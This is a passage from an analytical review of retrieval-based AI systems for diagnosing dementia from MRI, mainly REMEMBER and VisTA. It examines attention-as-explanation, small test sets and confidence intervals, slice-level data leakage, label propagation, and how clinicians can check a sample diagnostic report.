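Here the case with the smallest weight has more influence than the other two together, and the scan has far more than all three. REMEMBER's real final network has a hidden layer, so its output doesn't divide into separate contributions this neatly.

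The weights can also make almost no difference. Two cases with the same abnormality and dementia labels have identical stock sentences, which supply half the numbers that go into their evidence vectors. If the vectors are nearly the same, swapping weights of 57% and 36% will barely change the average.

According to one of the paper's appendices, the reported diagnosis comes from the zero-shot version. If it does, the attention weights would describe contributions to a different prediction from the one at the top of the report, because they belong to the evidence-guided calculation.

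### The dispute over attention as explanation

Since at least 2019, researchers have argued about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, mostly using models that classify text. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that, if so, removing words with high weights should affect the prediction, and so should using very different weights. They found that neither reliably did. For one negative film review, the model put much of its attention on the word "waste", but moving the attention to other words, such as "was", left the prediction essentially unchanged.

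They also measured how closely the weights matched the effect of leaving out each word, on a scale where 0 means no correspondence and 1 means perfect agreement. For hospital records of patients with diabetes or anaemia, the average was about 0.4. Agreement was much better in simple models that process each word separately. In the main models, each word's vector also contained information about the words around it, so the weight on a word partly reflected its neighbours.

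REMEMBER is closer to the simple models in this respect, because it computes each evidence vector from a single case. Its weights may therefore reflect the relative importance of the three cases better than the text results suggest. But they don't show how much the new scan influenced the diagnosis.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted Jain and Wallace's comparison of attention weights with the effect of leaving out words. They objected to the experiments with altered weights because Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text, without finding a trained model that would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation", so finding another set of weights doesn't refute it.

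"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed checking whether a model needs attention by making all its attention weights equal. On one set of news articles, F1 barely changed, from 0.964 to 0.960, so the weights could not explain much. On diabetes records, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. In a second test, a simpler model scored 0.753 on the diabetes records when given the original model's weights, compared with 0.404 when the weights were equal. It scored only 0.503 with weights from a model trained to attend differently, so the original weights contained useful information that the alternatives lacked. But on anaemia records, the alternative weights worked just as well.

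The two sides disagree largely about what an explanation has to do. If a plausible account of how the model combined its inputs is enough, attention can sometimes provide one. But a doctor who asks whether a past patient affected the diagnosis is asking about cause and effect, and Jain and Wallace's objection is stronger there. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side.

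Recent experiments suggest that the answer depends on the system and the task. *CVTA* (2026) reports that removing the three variables with the least attention had almost no effect on the errors of a model that predicts irregularly timed measurements, and takes this as evidence that the attention weights are faithful. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) tested one attention mechanism on two tasks in detecting fake speech. In one task, attention correlated with actual influence at 0.62. In the other, the correlation was −0.28 and not statistically significant, and removing a set of voice features that the model consistently attended to made it more accurate.

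### Removing, relabelling and replacing cases

Developers can change the cases and run the system again to see whether the diagnosis changes, rather than rely on attention weights. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recommends this kind of intervention, citing earlier work in which removing high-attention words often had little effect, while removing low-attention words sometimes had a large one.

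The simplest test is to remove one of the three cases. If the diagnosis or its percentage changes, that case had an influence. If nothing changes, the other two may have supplied the same information, so the tester should also remove all three. However, a network that has always received three cases may behave strangely when it gets none.

In a more specific test, the tester keeps the past patient's image but changes the label from "Alzheimer's disease" to "vascular dementia". In REMEMBER, the tester would also need to edit the original description, which might otherwise still mention Alzheimer's disease. If the diagnosis changes to match the new label, the system depends on the reference standard, and a wrong label in the collection could cause a wrong diagnosis. If it doesn't, correcting the collection's labels won't correct this patient's diagnosis.

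The third test replaces a retrieved case with an unrelated one, which keeps the input in its usual form. *DynamicDx* (2026), a study of AI diagnosis from video, did this with lists of possible causes. For each of 71 patients, the researchers replaced the correct list with one retrieved for a patient in another category, cut to the same length. A dementia test could use three cases with a different diagnosis, because random cases would often share the patient's diagnosis and make the system look less dependent on its cases than it is.

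A tester should record changes in the percentages as well as in the diagnosis, and include patients the system misdiagnosed. REMEMBER takes less than 200 milliseconds per image, so it could probably run several of these tests for every new patient in about a second. *REMEMBER* reports no such tests for individual patients.

*LVLM-Aware Multimodal Retrieval for RAG-Based Medical Diagnosis with General-Purpose Models* (Mazor and Hope, 2025) reports similar checks on a system called CLARE. CLARE gives a model the patient's image with one retrieved case at a time, then averages the answers, giving more similar cases more weight. The answers from different cases are therefore easy to compare. They conflicted for between 3% and 93% of images, depending on the model and the dataset. The highest figure came from eye images with 14 possible labels, where there are many ways to disagree.

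Such conflicts show that the cases do influence the model, and that this influence can be harmful. In one example, a standard retrieval system classified a benign breast ultrasound as cancer after retrieving an image of a cancer. Images with conflicting answers were also harder for models that received no cases. A clinician might therefore want to know about a conflict even if the averaged diagnosis seems clear.

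Mazor and Hope also tested CLARE with random cases in place of the retrieved ones, and with no cases at all. Either way, it generally performed about as well as or better than a model without retrieval. When they kept the retrieved cases but removed the patient's image, CLARE still did better than guessing, so the cases alone contained some information about the answer.

Another approach is to design the system so that each case's contribution is explicit. *MKG-CARE* (2026) criticizes existing retrieval methods for lacking a way to measure this. Its model first makes a prediction from the new image alone, then combines it with weighted predictions for the retrieved images, so a reader can see how much each retrieved image counted. However, the model weights its own predictions for past patients' images, and these may differ from the patients' confirmed diagnoses.

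### Evaluations of similarity-based explanations

In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020), Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues compared 14 ways of choosing past examples to explain a prediction, using ordinary images, texts and tables rather than medical scans. To test faithfulness, they ranked the training examples by similarity using a trained model, then again using the same model with random weights. If the two rankings are almost the same, the examples can't reveal much about what the model learned.

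Comparing the raw images always fails this test because it doesn't involve the model. With cosine similarity, it still found an example of the predicted class about 67% of the time. So a retrieved patient whose diagnosis matches the prediction is weak evidence that the model used anything like that patient to reach its answer.

Cosine similarity between embeddings from the model's last hidden layer passed the test. The top example belonged to the predicted class 89% of the time, but to the same subclass only 64%. REMEMBER's "other dementia" category could have this problem, since it includes both vascular dementia and dementia with Lewy bodies.

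The best method compared how each example would change the model's weights during training. The examples it chose belonged to the predicted class 99.6% of the time, partly because the calculation includes that class. Hanawa and colleagues count this as a strength, because people may lose confidence in a model that explains "cat" with a picture of a dog. It could be a weakness for a doctor looking for errors. If the model wrongly predicts Alzheimer's disease, this method will nearly always choose an Alzheimer's patient, whereas a similar patient with another disease might have alerted the doctor to the error.

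The training examples that shaped a model may look less convincing than similar cases. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) traced a correct diagnosis of an enlarged heart on a chest X-ray to the training examples that had influenced it most, which included patients with other heart and lung abnormalities. REMEMBER's reference cases are also training images, so they may have influenced its weights even if removing them from the search doesn't change the diagnosis.

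Similar cases retrieved using the model's own embeddings can still help developers find its faults. Šefčík and Benesova (2021), in *Improving a neural network model by explanation-guided training*, used a tumour-grading network to retrieve similar brain scans. They drew lines between the features that made each pair similar, and many of the lines led to areas outside the tumour. After they retrained the network to concentrate on the tumour, its accuracy rose from 72% to 79%. Someone comparing the scans without the lines would naturally have looked at the tumours and missed the fault.

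Written explanations need the same scrutiny. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested whether the medical concepts that language models cited for their clinical answers drove those answers. Only 19% of the cited symptoms and 32% of the anatomical terms did. A language model may likewise mention a retrieved patient in its reasoning without having used that patient's case to reach its answer.

### When prototypes look similar only to the model

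Prototype networks such as PIPNet3D avoid part of this problem because they calculate the diagnosis directly from the prototype scores. But a clinician can know exactly how much a prototype counted toward the diagnosis and still misunderstand what it detected.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed this with ProtoPNet, an early prototype network, and photographs of birds. They chose a prototype that the network had correctly matched to a bird's head, then added noise too faint for people to notice, to raise the match with the bird's stomach and lower the match with its head. The network then matched the head prototype to the stomach, with a very high similarity score, and still classified the species correctly.

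Deliberate noise is unlikely in a clinic, but their second experiment is more realistic. They compressed the training photographs of half the species, as a website might to save space. When they showed the network uncompressed photographs of those species, the similarity scores fell sharply, although the pictures looked almost the same to people. The network had been using traces of the compression, and its explanations didn't reveal this. A network trained on MINDset could learn a similar shortcut from the way publishers processed the images in MINDset. Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that noise in MRI scans could also cause such failures. Training on more varied images made the networks more robust but less accurate.

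People's similarity ratings also differ from the models' scores. In *HIVE* (2021), participants rated how similar image parts were to the prototypes that the ProtoTree network had matched them with. Their ratings were almost unrelated to the network's scores, with a correlation of 0.06. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes this method because people use fine-grained rating scales inconsistently and the study hid the scores the models used. These problems could have weakened the correlation, but they don't explain Hoffmann and colleagues' results, which involved no ratings.

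Showing several examples of each prototype can help. In a user study in *This Looks Like Those* (2023), people who saw several examples answered 62.1% of the questions correctly. Those who saw ProtoPNet's single examples answered 51.5% correctly, which was not significantly better than guessing.

Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, reviewed 53 papers on networks that use prototypical parts and concluded that the gap between human and computed similarity remains unresolved. They also found that, in medical applications, these networks often learn irrelevant prototypes and have trouble capturing the region that matters.

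*Engram Memory Network* (2026) reports prototypes that look about 17% more like the new image than those of the best earlier method. The researchers measured the similarity with formulas that approximate human perception because they considered a study with people impractical.

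## Results from small and unlabelled data

Hospitals have many brain scans but few confirmed diagnoses, so a system that could learn from a handful of labelled cases would be very useful. *REMEMBER* presents retrieval as a way to build one and reports "robust zero- and few-shot performance". This is plausible because a system that can look up past cases doesn't have to store everything about a disease in its weights. But the encoder that finds those cases must be trained to recognise relevant ones, and any labels used to train it count towards the labelled data the system needs.

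### Accuracy on 50 images

The table gives the main accuracy figures for VisTA and REMEMBER on MINDset and on a public set of MRI slices labelled by dementia severity.

| Test | Same answer every time | VisTA | REMEMBER, zero-shot | REMEMBER, evidence-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINDset: dementia or not | 80% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| MINDset: no dementia, Alzheimer's disease or another dementia | 52% | 42% | 42% | 86% |
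| Public dataset: dementia or not | 50% | 52–58% | 97% | 97% |
| Public dataset: four levels of severity | 50% | 38% | 91% | 94% |

The first column of figures shows what a program would score if it ignored the scan and always gave the most common answer. Of MINDset's 50 test images, 40 show dementia, so always answering "dementia" scores 80%. ConVIRT, an older image-and-text network that both papers use for comparison, gave that answer for every image.

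*VisTA* reports results that amount to 44 correct answers out of 50. The system recognized dementia in 38 of the 40 images that showed it and correctly ruled it out in 6 of the other 10. Always answering "dementia" would have got those 6 wrong and the 2 missed cases right. Two equally accurate methods would differ at least this unevenly in about 29% of such comparisons, so the test can't establish that VisTA is better than a fixed answer. REMEMBER's evidence-guided version got 48 right, including 9 that the fixed answer would get wrong, and missed 1 that it would get right. Equally accurate methods would differ at least that unevenly only about 2% of the time, so this version has probably learned something useful about the images.

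Naming the disease was harder than detecting dementia. VisTA and the zero-shot version of REMEMBER each sorted 21 of the 50 images correctly into three categories, fewer than the 26 that answering "Alzheimer's disease" every time would have got right. In a separate test of Alzheimer's disease against everything else, VisTA recognized only 12 of the 26 Alzheimer's images. The evidence-guided version of REMEMBER classified 43 of the 50 images correctly, though perhaps mostly because of its extra training on labelled diagnoses. In detecting dementia, it got only one more image right than the zero-shot version.

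### How much a small test can establish

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true accuracies that fit a test result reasonably well. If researchers repeated the test on many fresh sets of images, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. Wilson's formula, which works fairly well for small samples, is:

interval = [p + z²/(2n) ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of correct answers, n is the number of images, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For REMEMBER's 48 out of 50, p is 0.96, and the formula gives (0.998 ± 0.067) / 1.077, or about 87% to 99%. VisTA's interval is 76% to 94%, which includes 80%, the accuracy of always giving the same answer.

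The uncertainty is much larger for people without dementia. REMEMBER's specificity of 90% comes from clearing 9 of 10 images, and the interval runs from about 60% to 98%. If a memory clinic used the system on 500 people without dementia, it would wrongly diagnose dementia in 10 of them at a specificity of 98%, but in 200 at 60%. Ten images are too few to show whether the system is closer to the first case, where it might be worth having, or the second, where it would be dangerous to rely on.

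These intervals account only for random sampling error. They assume that the images are a random sample of the patients a doctor would see, whereas MINDset's came from textbooks, articles and teaching websites. They also assume that each image is independent of the others, but a teaching website often shows several pictures of the same brain. *VisTA* describes keeping the test images separate from the training images, but doesn't mention keeping all the images from one patient or one article in the same set.

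Choosing the best of several versions of a model can also inflate its reported accuracy. The VisTA team trained four versions with different texts and compared them on the same 50 images it used to report the final performance. Accuracy on the dementia question ranged from 78% to 88%. When versions differ by only a few images, the best score is usually partly luck, and that version would probably do slightly worse on new images.

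Another doubt is that REMEMBER gives its training size as 150 images, but MINDset has only 170, which leaves too few for a separate test set of 50. The results don't fit a test set of the remaining 20 images, because 94% of 20 isn't a whole number. The baseline scores also match those in *VisTA* exactly, which suggests that both papers used the same 50 test images. The figure of 150 may be a mistake for 120. If it is correct, at least 30 of the 50 test images were also training images, and the 96% would be weak evidence of performance on new patients.

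### Training on a few examples per class

To test REMEMBER with fewer labels, the team trained it on 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 labelled examples per class and averaged the results over ten runs. With 20 examples per class, F1 for abnormality type was 86.4%, compared with 88.2% with the full training set. For dementia severity on the public dataset, F1 was 69.2% with ten examples per class and 69.5% with the full set. Taken at face value, the severity scores suggest that the system needs almost no labelled data for that task.

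However, the encoder had already learned from the labels. *REMEMBER* describes it as frozen during these evaluations, meaning its weights no longer changed, and doesn't mention training a new encoder for each smaller set. If the encoder has already grouped the slices by severity, the final network only has to learn which group is which, and a few examples are enough. The experiment therefore measures how few labels the final network needs after the encoder has been trained on all of them.

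The MINDset results are also less impressive than the term "few-shot" makes them sound, because MINDset is so small. Taking 20 images from each of the four classes would use 80 of the 120 training images, and taking 100 from each would require 400, more than twice as many as the whole dataset contains. The team suggests that larger samples brought no meaningful gain because some classes have fewer than 20 training images. If so, the later runs added images only to the common classes.

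The team also did not report how a version without retrieval performed at each sample size. Retrieval might help most when labels are scarce, as the argument for it implies, or a plain classifier attached to the same encoder might have done just as well. To find out, researchers would have to limit the labels available to the encoder, the reference collection and the final network at the same time, then compare versions with and without retrieval as the number of labels grew.

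Retrieval has a practical advantage for rare diseases because a hospital can add new cases to the collection without retraining the model. If a hospital adds three cases of corticobasal degeneration, a clinician may then see one of them beside a similar scan, although the encoder might represent them poorly if it has never learned to detect the disease. REMEMBER's final network still couldn't identify the disease, because it can only choose among "no dementia", "Alzheimer's disease" and "other dementia".

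### Why the 97% isn't zero-shot

Zero-shot diagnosis normally means that the system has had no labelled examples of the task. BiomedCLIP, the network both systems are based on, comes closest to this because nobody trained it specifically to recognize dementia. When the VisTA team used it to classify the public dataset's 1,280 test slices, it labelled nearly all of them "no dementia" and scored 49%.

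VisTA had learned from MINDset but not from the public dataset, so its score on the public dataset shows how well its training carries over to a new source of images. Its main version made the opposite mistake from BiomedCLIP, recognizing every slice with dementia but correctly classifying only 2.4% of those without, for an accuracy of 52%. A version trained on texts that gave both the abnormality and the type of dementia reached an accuracy of 58% and an area under the curve of 0.64. That is better than guessing, which gives 0.5, but far too low for diagnosis. *VisTA* attributes the drop in performance to differences in data quality and format.

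REMEMBER's "zero-shot" version scored 97% on the same slices. The main difference is that REMEMBER's encoder had trained on the public dataset's severity labels, presumably those of the 5,120 slices reserved for training. Each training slice came with one of four sentences, such as one describing "noticeable atrophic changes" for mild dementia. The system assessed severity in the test by choosing among the same four sentences.

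This is ordinary supervised learning, with sentences as labels instead of class numbers. The system is "zero-shot" only in the sense that it has no additional classifier trained on top of the encoder. A hospital repeating the result on its own scans would have to assume that it needed thousands of labelled slices, and zero-shot methods are supposed to avoid that labelling.

The labelled slices are therefore the most likely reason for most of the improvement over VisTA, although REMEMBER also used more detailed sentences. Retrieval can't be the reason, because the zero-shot calculation doesn't use the retrieved cases. Adding them in the evidence-guided version raised accuracy from 97.19% to 97.27%, or one more correct slice out of 1,280.

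### When slices of one patient are in both sets

Even as a supervised result, 97% may be much too high. An MRI scan consists of many slices, and neighbouring slices of one brain look almost the same. If researchers assign slices to the training and test sets at random, most patients will have slices in both, a problem called slice-level leakage. A network can then answer correctly by recognizing the patient, whose skull shape, folds and ventricles appeared in the training data with a diagnosis. This would not work for a new patient.

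In *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) measured how much difference this makes. They trained three networks to separate patients from healthy people, first keeping all of a person's slices on the same side of the split and then dividing the slices at random. The table shows the range of accuracy across the three networks.

| People in the dataset | Split by patient | Split by slice |
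|---|---|---|
| 200, Alzheimer's disease or healthy (OASIS) | 66–69% | 94–99% |
| 200, Alzheimer's disease or healthy (ADNI) | 66–70% | 95–97% |
| 34, Alzheimer's disease or healthy (OASIS) | 54–57% | 99% |
| 200, early Parkinson's disease or healthy | 47–48% | 94–96% |
| 200, with random labels (OASIS) | 49–53% | 94–96% |

For the test in the last row, the team gave each person a random label, "Alzheimer's disease" or "healthy", and applied it to all of that person's slices. The labels were unrelated to the brains, so no network could predict them for a new person, and accuracy was about 50% when the team split the data by patient. When it split by slice, accuracy reached about 96%, which the networks could only have achieved by recognizing people. A network can therefore reach 96% accuracy on leaked data without learning anything about the disease.

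Among the Alzheimer's datasets with real labels, leakage inflated accuracy most in the smallest one. With 34 people instead of 200, the networks had less to learn from, and their accuracy on new patients fell to just above guessing, while their accuracy under the slice-level split stayed just as high. Leakage can therefore make a small dataset look sufficient when it isn't, which is a particular risk for claims that a method works with little data.

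The gap may be smaller for better networks. Yagis and colleagues acknowledge that their networks had overfitted, memorizing the training images instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones. With less overfitting, accuracy on new patients might have been higher. They cite a larger study of 666 people in which accuracy was 79% when the data were split by patient and 100% when they were split by slice, so splitting by slice still inflated accuracy by 21 percentage points.

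The wider literature shows a similar pattern. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis* (Young, Gates and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and graded each one's risk of leakage. The 27 low-risk studies, which confirmed that they split their data by patient, reported accuracies of 66–90%, while the six high-risk studies reported 95–99%. Only 2 of the 44 met all three of the review's criteria: splitting by patient, testing on an independent group, and accounting for confounders such as age and scanner. Confounders are differences between the diagnostic groups, other than the disease, that could give away the diagnosis.

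The group has only six studies, and the studies used different patients, kinds of data and tasks, so leakage may not explain the whole difference. The "high-risk" grade also covers other faults, such as having no separate test data. Young and colleagues report that the share of high-risk studies fell from 67% in 2016–2019 (two of three studies) to 10% in 2022–2023. The trend is encouraging, but there are too few studies to tell how large it is.

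### Whether the public dataset has leakage

REMEMBER's 97% accuracy is higher than that of every low-risk study in that review, which is a reason to check how the public dataset divides its patients between training and testing. But the dataset's page, *Alzheimer_MRI Disease Classification Dataset* (Salieh, 2023), lists only two fields for each entry, the image and its label. It doesn't name the hospitals or studies that supplied the scans. The images come already split into 5,120 for training and 1,280 for testing. Leakage can't be ruled out, because the page has no patient identifiers and doesn't explain how the images were split.

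Other evidence suggests that leakage is likely. The public dataset has 6,400 images in four classes, from "non-demented" to "moderate demented". *A hybrid CNN–BiLSTM network with additive attention for automated four-stage classification* (Deenadayalan, Shantharajah and Ramu, 2026) used a Kaggle collection with the same number of images and the same classes. It is probably the same collection, although neither source confirms this. The Kaggle collection has no patient identifiers either, so the team looked for near-duplicates. They shrank every slice to 32 by 32 pixels and compared each test slice with all the training slices by cosine similarity. For 91% of the test slices, at least one training slice had a similarity of 0.99 or more.

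One would expect this if neighbouring slices of the same brains were in both sets, but it doesn't prove that they were. At 32 by 32 pixels, slices from different people at the same height in the head also look much alike, and the team didn't measure how similar such slices usually are. Deenadayalan and colleagues also made their own split, so the 91% may not apply to the split REMEMBER used.

Their accuracy figures are harder to interpret. The main run scored 96% on slices from the collection and 71% on scans from OASIS, a drop consistent with leakage. But when the team repeated the training from three different random starting points, accuracy on the original collection averaged 45%. The team has not been able to explain the difference between 96% and 45%, so the drop on OASIS is weak evidence of leakage or anything else.

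A third collection, *Alzheimer MRI Preprocessed Dataset*, also has 6,400 images in the same four classes. According to its description, they came from "several websites, hospitals, and public repositories". If the public dataset has the same origin, a network could take another shortcut. If most scans of healthy brains came from one source and most scans of patients from another, the network could learn to recognize the source from the brightness or cropping of the images. Splitting the data by patient wouldn't prevent this, since scans of new patients from the same two sources would have the same differences in brightness or cropping.

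Without identifiers, readers also can't calculate the uncertainty in the 97.19% figure. If the 1,280 test slices came from 1,280 different people, the confidence interval would be about 96% to 98%. It would be much wider if they came from 100 people, because the results for slices of the same brain would tend to be right or wrong together.

In *3D MRI-Based Alzheimer's Disease Classification Using Multi-Modal 3D CNN*, Sifat, Akter and colleagues (2026) used identifiers to trace the patients in another, similar Kaggle collection, which contains 86,437 slices from 366 people in OASIS. A network scored 99.19% when they split the collection by slice, but only 79.25% on 53 test patients when they split it by patient. Answering "non-demented" every time would score about 78%, because 285 of the 366 people had that label, so nearly all of the network's apparent skill came from the way the slices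 were divided. Its macro-averaged F1 was only 0.435, since it had trouble recognizing the milder stages of dementia.

REMEMBER's encoder may recognize patients, or it may have learned a good deal about atrophy in training. Separating these explanations would require a test on new patients from a documented source, because a test on this dataset can't do it. This problem affects VisTA's public-dataset score less, because VisTA didn't train on any of those slices.

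### What unlabelled scans can add

Hospitals could also use scans that have no confirmed diagnosis. In self-supervised training, a network learns from a task made from the images themselves. It might learn to fill in a hidden part of a scan, or to give similar embeddings to two altered copies of the same scan. To do this well, the network has to learn how brains are built and how they vary. Researchers can then use a small number of labelled scans to find which variations go with which disease.

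This can reduce the number of labels needed, because the network no longer has to learn what a hippocampus or a ventricle looks like from the labelled scans. But the network learns whatever helps with its training task, which may have little to do with dementia. NeuroCBIR, for example, was much better at finding other scans of the same person than at finding people with the same diagnosis. BiomedCLIP had even more training data, but most biomedical images aren't brain scans, and it did no better than guessing on the public dataset.

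Researchers must still keep the test patients out of this first stage. A network trained on a test patient's unlabelled scan may represent that particular brain unusually well, even though it hasn't learned the diagnosis. The safest procedure is to set the test patients aside before any training starts.

An unlabelled scan is also easy to mistake for a healthy one. Sifat and colleagues found that only 235 of the 416 people in OASIS had a dementia rating, and that 135 of those had no dementia. The Kaggle collection labels 285 people "non-demented", so at least 150 of them had no rating to support the label. The team suspects that whoever prepared the collection treated missing ratings as healthy. OASIS includes people as young as 18. If the unrated people were mostly young, a network could separate them from the patients by signs of age, and its accuracy would be weak evidence that it could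 distinguish a healthy 75-year-old from one with dementia.

Another approach is to have a program guess the missing labels, producing what are called pseudo-labels. *Weakly Supervised Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis Using MRI and Clinical Data* (2026) derives them from clinical information that hospitals already have, such as cognitive scores, and trains a network on them in several rounds so that experts need to label fewer scans. But cognitive scores measure how well a person functions and can't establish which disease is causing any impairment, so the network may learn to reproduce a rough clinical guess. If each round also builds on the labels from the one before, an early mistake can become harder to detect because the network has been trained to reproduce it.

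### How spreading labels can spread errors

The Mayo Clinic's similarity network starts from stronger evidence. It uses label propagation to spread the diagnoses of 204 autopsied patients across 1,495 FDG-PET scans. For every autopsy, there are about six scans without one, which the hospital couldn't use as reference cases if it required autopsy confirmation. If similar patterns of glucose use indicate the same disease, spreading the labels is a sensible way to use those scans.

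A small example shows how it works. Suppose four patients form a chain, with equally strong links between neighbours:

Anna – Ben – Carla – David

Autopsies showed that Anna and David both had Alzheimer's disease, so each has an Alzheimer's score of 1. Ben's score is the average of Anna's and Carla's, and Carla's is the average of Ben's and David's, so Ben's and Carla's scores are also 1.

Now suppose someone recorded David's autopsy result incorrectly as 0. The equations become:

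Ben = (1 + Carla) / 2

Carla = (Ben + 0) / 2

The solution is 0.67 for Ben and 0.33 for Carla. One wrong entry has moved Carla's score below one half, so a system with that cut-off would now classify her as not having Alzheimer's disease. The error has also lowered Ben's score, although he has no direct link to David.

Autopsy diagnoses are among the more reliable labels, so wrong links between patients are probably a bigger danger than wrong labels. If two scans look alike because they came from the same scanner, the network will pass a diagnosis from one patient to the other even when the autopsy was correct. A disease label can also spread to patients who have a different disease that looks similar on FDG-PET. The method can't assign a disease that none of the autopsied patients had, and a patient with such a disease would still receive scores for other diseases, based on the most similar-looking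 patients.

Spread labels can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose ten of a new patient's neighbours have high Alzheimer's scores, but all ten scores come mainly from one autopsy. Listing them as ten Alzheimer's cases would suggest ten independent confirmations when there was only one. If the hospital then saved the new patient's estimate as a confirmed diagnosis, the next search could count it as an eleventh confirmed case.

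The Mayo team's test, which hid one autopsy result at a time, is a reasonable check of whether neighbouring scans tend to share a disease, but it included only patients who had an autopsy. These patients may have been older or more severely ill than those who didn't have one, and may also have been closer in the network to other autopsied patients. A harder test would hide all the autopsy results in one part of the network, or from one hospital, and measure how accuracy changes with distance to the nearest patient whose result is still visible.

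A collection that includes spread labels should therefore store them as estimates, separately from the autopsy results, and record which autopsies contributed most to each. If a pathologist later revised one of those results, the hospital could recalculate every score that depended on it. A clinician could also ask to see the autopsied cases, even when their scans were not the closest matches.

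## What a clinician can check in a report

*REMEMBER* includes a sample of the report a clinician would receive. The paper calls the example simplified and doesn't present it as a real patient's, so the team may have invented the numbers. The report predicts MTL atrophy (91%), Alzheimer's disease (89%) and mild dementia (72%), and lists three reference cases:

| Case | Similarity | Attention weight | Abnormality | Dementia label | Description, in short |
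|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 57% | MTL atrophy | Alzheimer's disease | Severe hippocampal shrinkage |
| 2 | 0.89 | 36% | MTL atrophy | Alzheimer's disease | Moderate atrophy next to the hippocampus |
| 3 | 0.85 | 7% | WMH | Other dementia | Scattered WMH, suggesting small-vessel disease |

### The report line by line

A clinician would need different things to check each part of this report.

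| Part of the report | What a clinician needs to check it |
|---|---|
| MTL atrophy | The patient's full MRI scan |
| Alzheimer's disease | Biomarkers, history and follow-up |
| Mild dementia | Cognitive tests and an account of the patient's daily life |
| Similarity of the cases | The cases' images, which the sample doesn't include |
| Diagnoses of the cases | The past patients' original records |
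| Percentages and attention weights | Access to the system, and tests on many patients |

Medial temporal lobe (MTL) atrophy is the easiest to check, because a radiologist can grade it by eye. Radiologists grade it on coronal slices, whereas REMEMBER takes a single axial (horizontal) slice as input. The radiologist would therefore use images the system never received, which makes the check fairly independent.

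A patient could have extensive white matter hyperintensities (WMH) even though the report gives WMH only 4%. The system has to choose one of four abnormality types, and their percentages add up to 100%, so a patient with a very small hippocampus and extensive WMH could get 91% for MTL atrophy and 4% for WMH. The clinician still has to look for WMH on the right type of MRI image.

The reference cases are hard to check. *REMEMBER*'s abstract describes a report with reference images, but the template has only a short description of each case. A clinician can compare the patient's scan with the phrase "moderate atrophy in the parahippocampal region", but so many scans would fit it that a match means little. The template also omits each past patient's age, the source of the image and the evidence for the diagnosis. Clinical diagnoses of dementia are wrong often enough that a doctor would want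 to see that evidence.

*VisTA* reports its findings in prose. It combines a stock description of the predicted abnormality with descriptions of the retrieved cases, and a small language model rewrites the result. If the text mentions a shrunken hippocampus, the phrase may come from the stock description or from another patient's record. A clinician can check the scan to see whether this patient's hippocampus has shrunk, but can't tell from the text where the phrase came from. REMEMBER's table makes the source clearer because it keeps the past patients' findings separate from the new patient's.

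### A severe match for mild dementia

The most similar case in the sample has severe hippocampal shrinkage, yet the report grades the patient's dementia as mild. Both could be right, because some people cope well with daily life despite a lot of atrophy.

But REMEMBER learned to grade severity from sentences that link it to atrophy, which is "noticeable" in mild dementia and "pronounced" in moderate dementia. By that standard, if a scan closely resembles a case of severe atrophy, REMEMBER should probably favour "moderate", which got only 8%.

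If a report grades a patient as "mild" but shows a similar past case with severe atrophy, the patient may have severe atrophy and mild symptoms, or the grade may be wrong. The search may also have returned a severe case for a patient with mild atrophy, since the abnormality labels it was trained on don't distinguish mild from severe atrophy. A clinician could work out which explanation is right by grading the patient's atrophy and testing their memory.

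However, the report does not flag the mismatch. A busy reader could easily take the top case as support for the whole prediction, including "mild", even though retrieved cases did not significantly improve REMEMBER's grading of severity.

### What "91%" means

The sample's percentages can't come from *REMEMBER*'s formula for zero-shot diagnosis. Even if one of four options had a cosine similarity of 1 and the others had −1, its percentage would be only:

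e¹ / (e¹ + 3e⁻¹) = 2.718 / (2.718 + 1.104) = 71.1%

The limit for one of three options is 78.7%. The sample gives 91% to one of four abnormality types, 89% to one of three diagnoses and 72% to one of four severity levels, so all three figures are too high.

If the system also divides the similarities by a temperature, the percentages depend heavily on the temperature chosen. The sample gives MTL atrophy 91% and "normal" 3%. At a temperature of 0.1, the scan's similarity to the MTL atrophy sentence would have to be 0.34 higher than its similarity to the "normal" one to produce those percentages. At 0.01, a difference of 0.034 would be enough. The figures could also come from the evidence-guided version, whose final network has no such limit, or the team may have made them up for the template. A clinician who saw only the report couldn't tell which temperature was used or where the figures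 came from.

Even if clinicians knew the formula, it wouldn't be enough to tell them whether the percentage is accurate. Most readers will take "Alzheimer's disease, 89%" to mean that about 89 of every 100 patients with this result have the disease. Researchers call a system calibrated if that is true, and they test it by comparing the percentages with the actual diagnoses of many patients. *REMEMBER* reports no such test. Even if a system was calibrated on textbook images, its percentages could be badly wrong in a memory clinic, where the share of patients with Alzheimer's disease might be different.

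The three cases alone would support a lower figure for Alzheimer's disease. Weighting each case's diagnosis by its similarity gives (0.94 + 0.89) / 2.68, or 68%. The third case, with WMH and another dementia, is nearly as similar to the patient as the second. It may be the most useful line in the report for a sceptical doctor, because it suggests a specific alternative to look for.

VisTA's percentages are also ambiguous. According to the methods section, they come from a classifier that combines the scan, the predicted abnormality and the retrieved cases. The evaluation section describes them as the probability of each type of dementia given the predicted abnormality. If the second description is accurate, "81%" may mostly reflect how often MTL atrophy and Alzheimer's disease occur together in the collection, and little else about the patient.

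### VisTA's three examples

*VisTA* works through three images, one of which the system got right.

| Image | VisTA's answer | Similarity of the closest cases | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious MTL atrophy | Alzheimer's disease, 81% | 0.960, 0.959, 0.957 | Yes |
| Mild MTL atrophy | No dementia, 54% | 0.57, 0.47, 0.45 | No |
| Noisy image of a normal brain | Other dementia, 57% | 0.52 at best | No |

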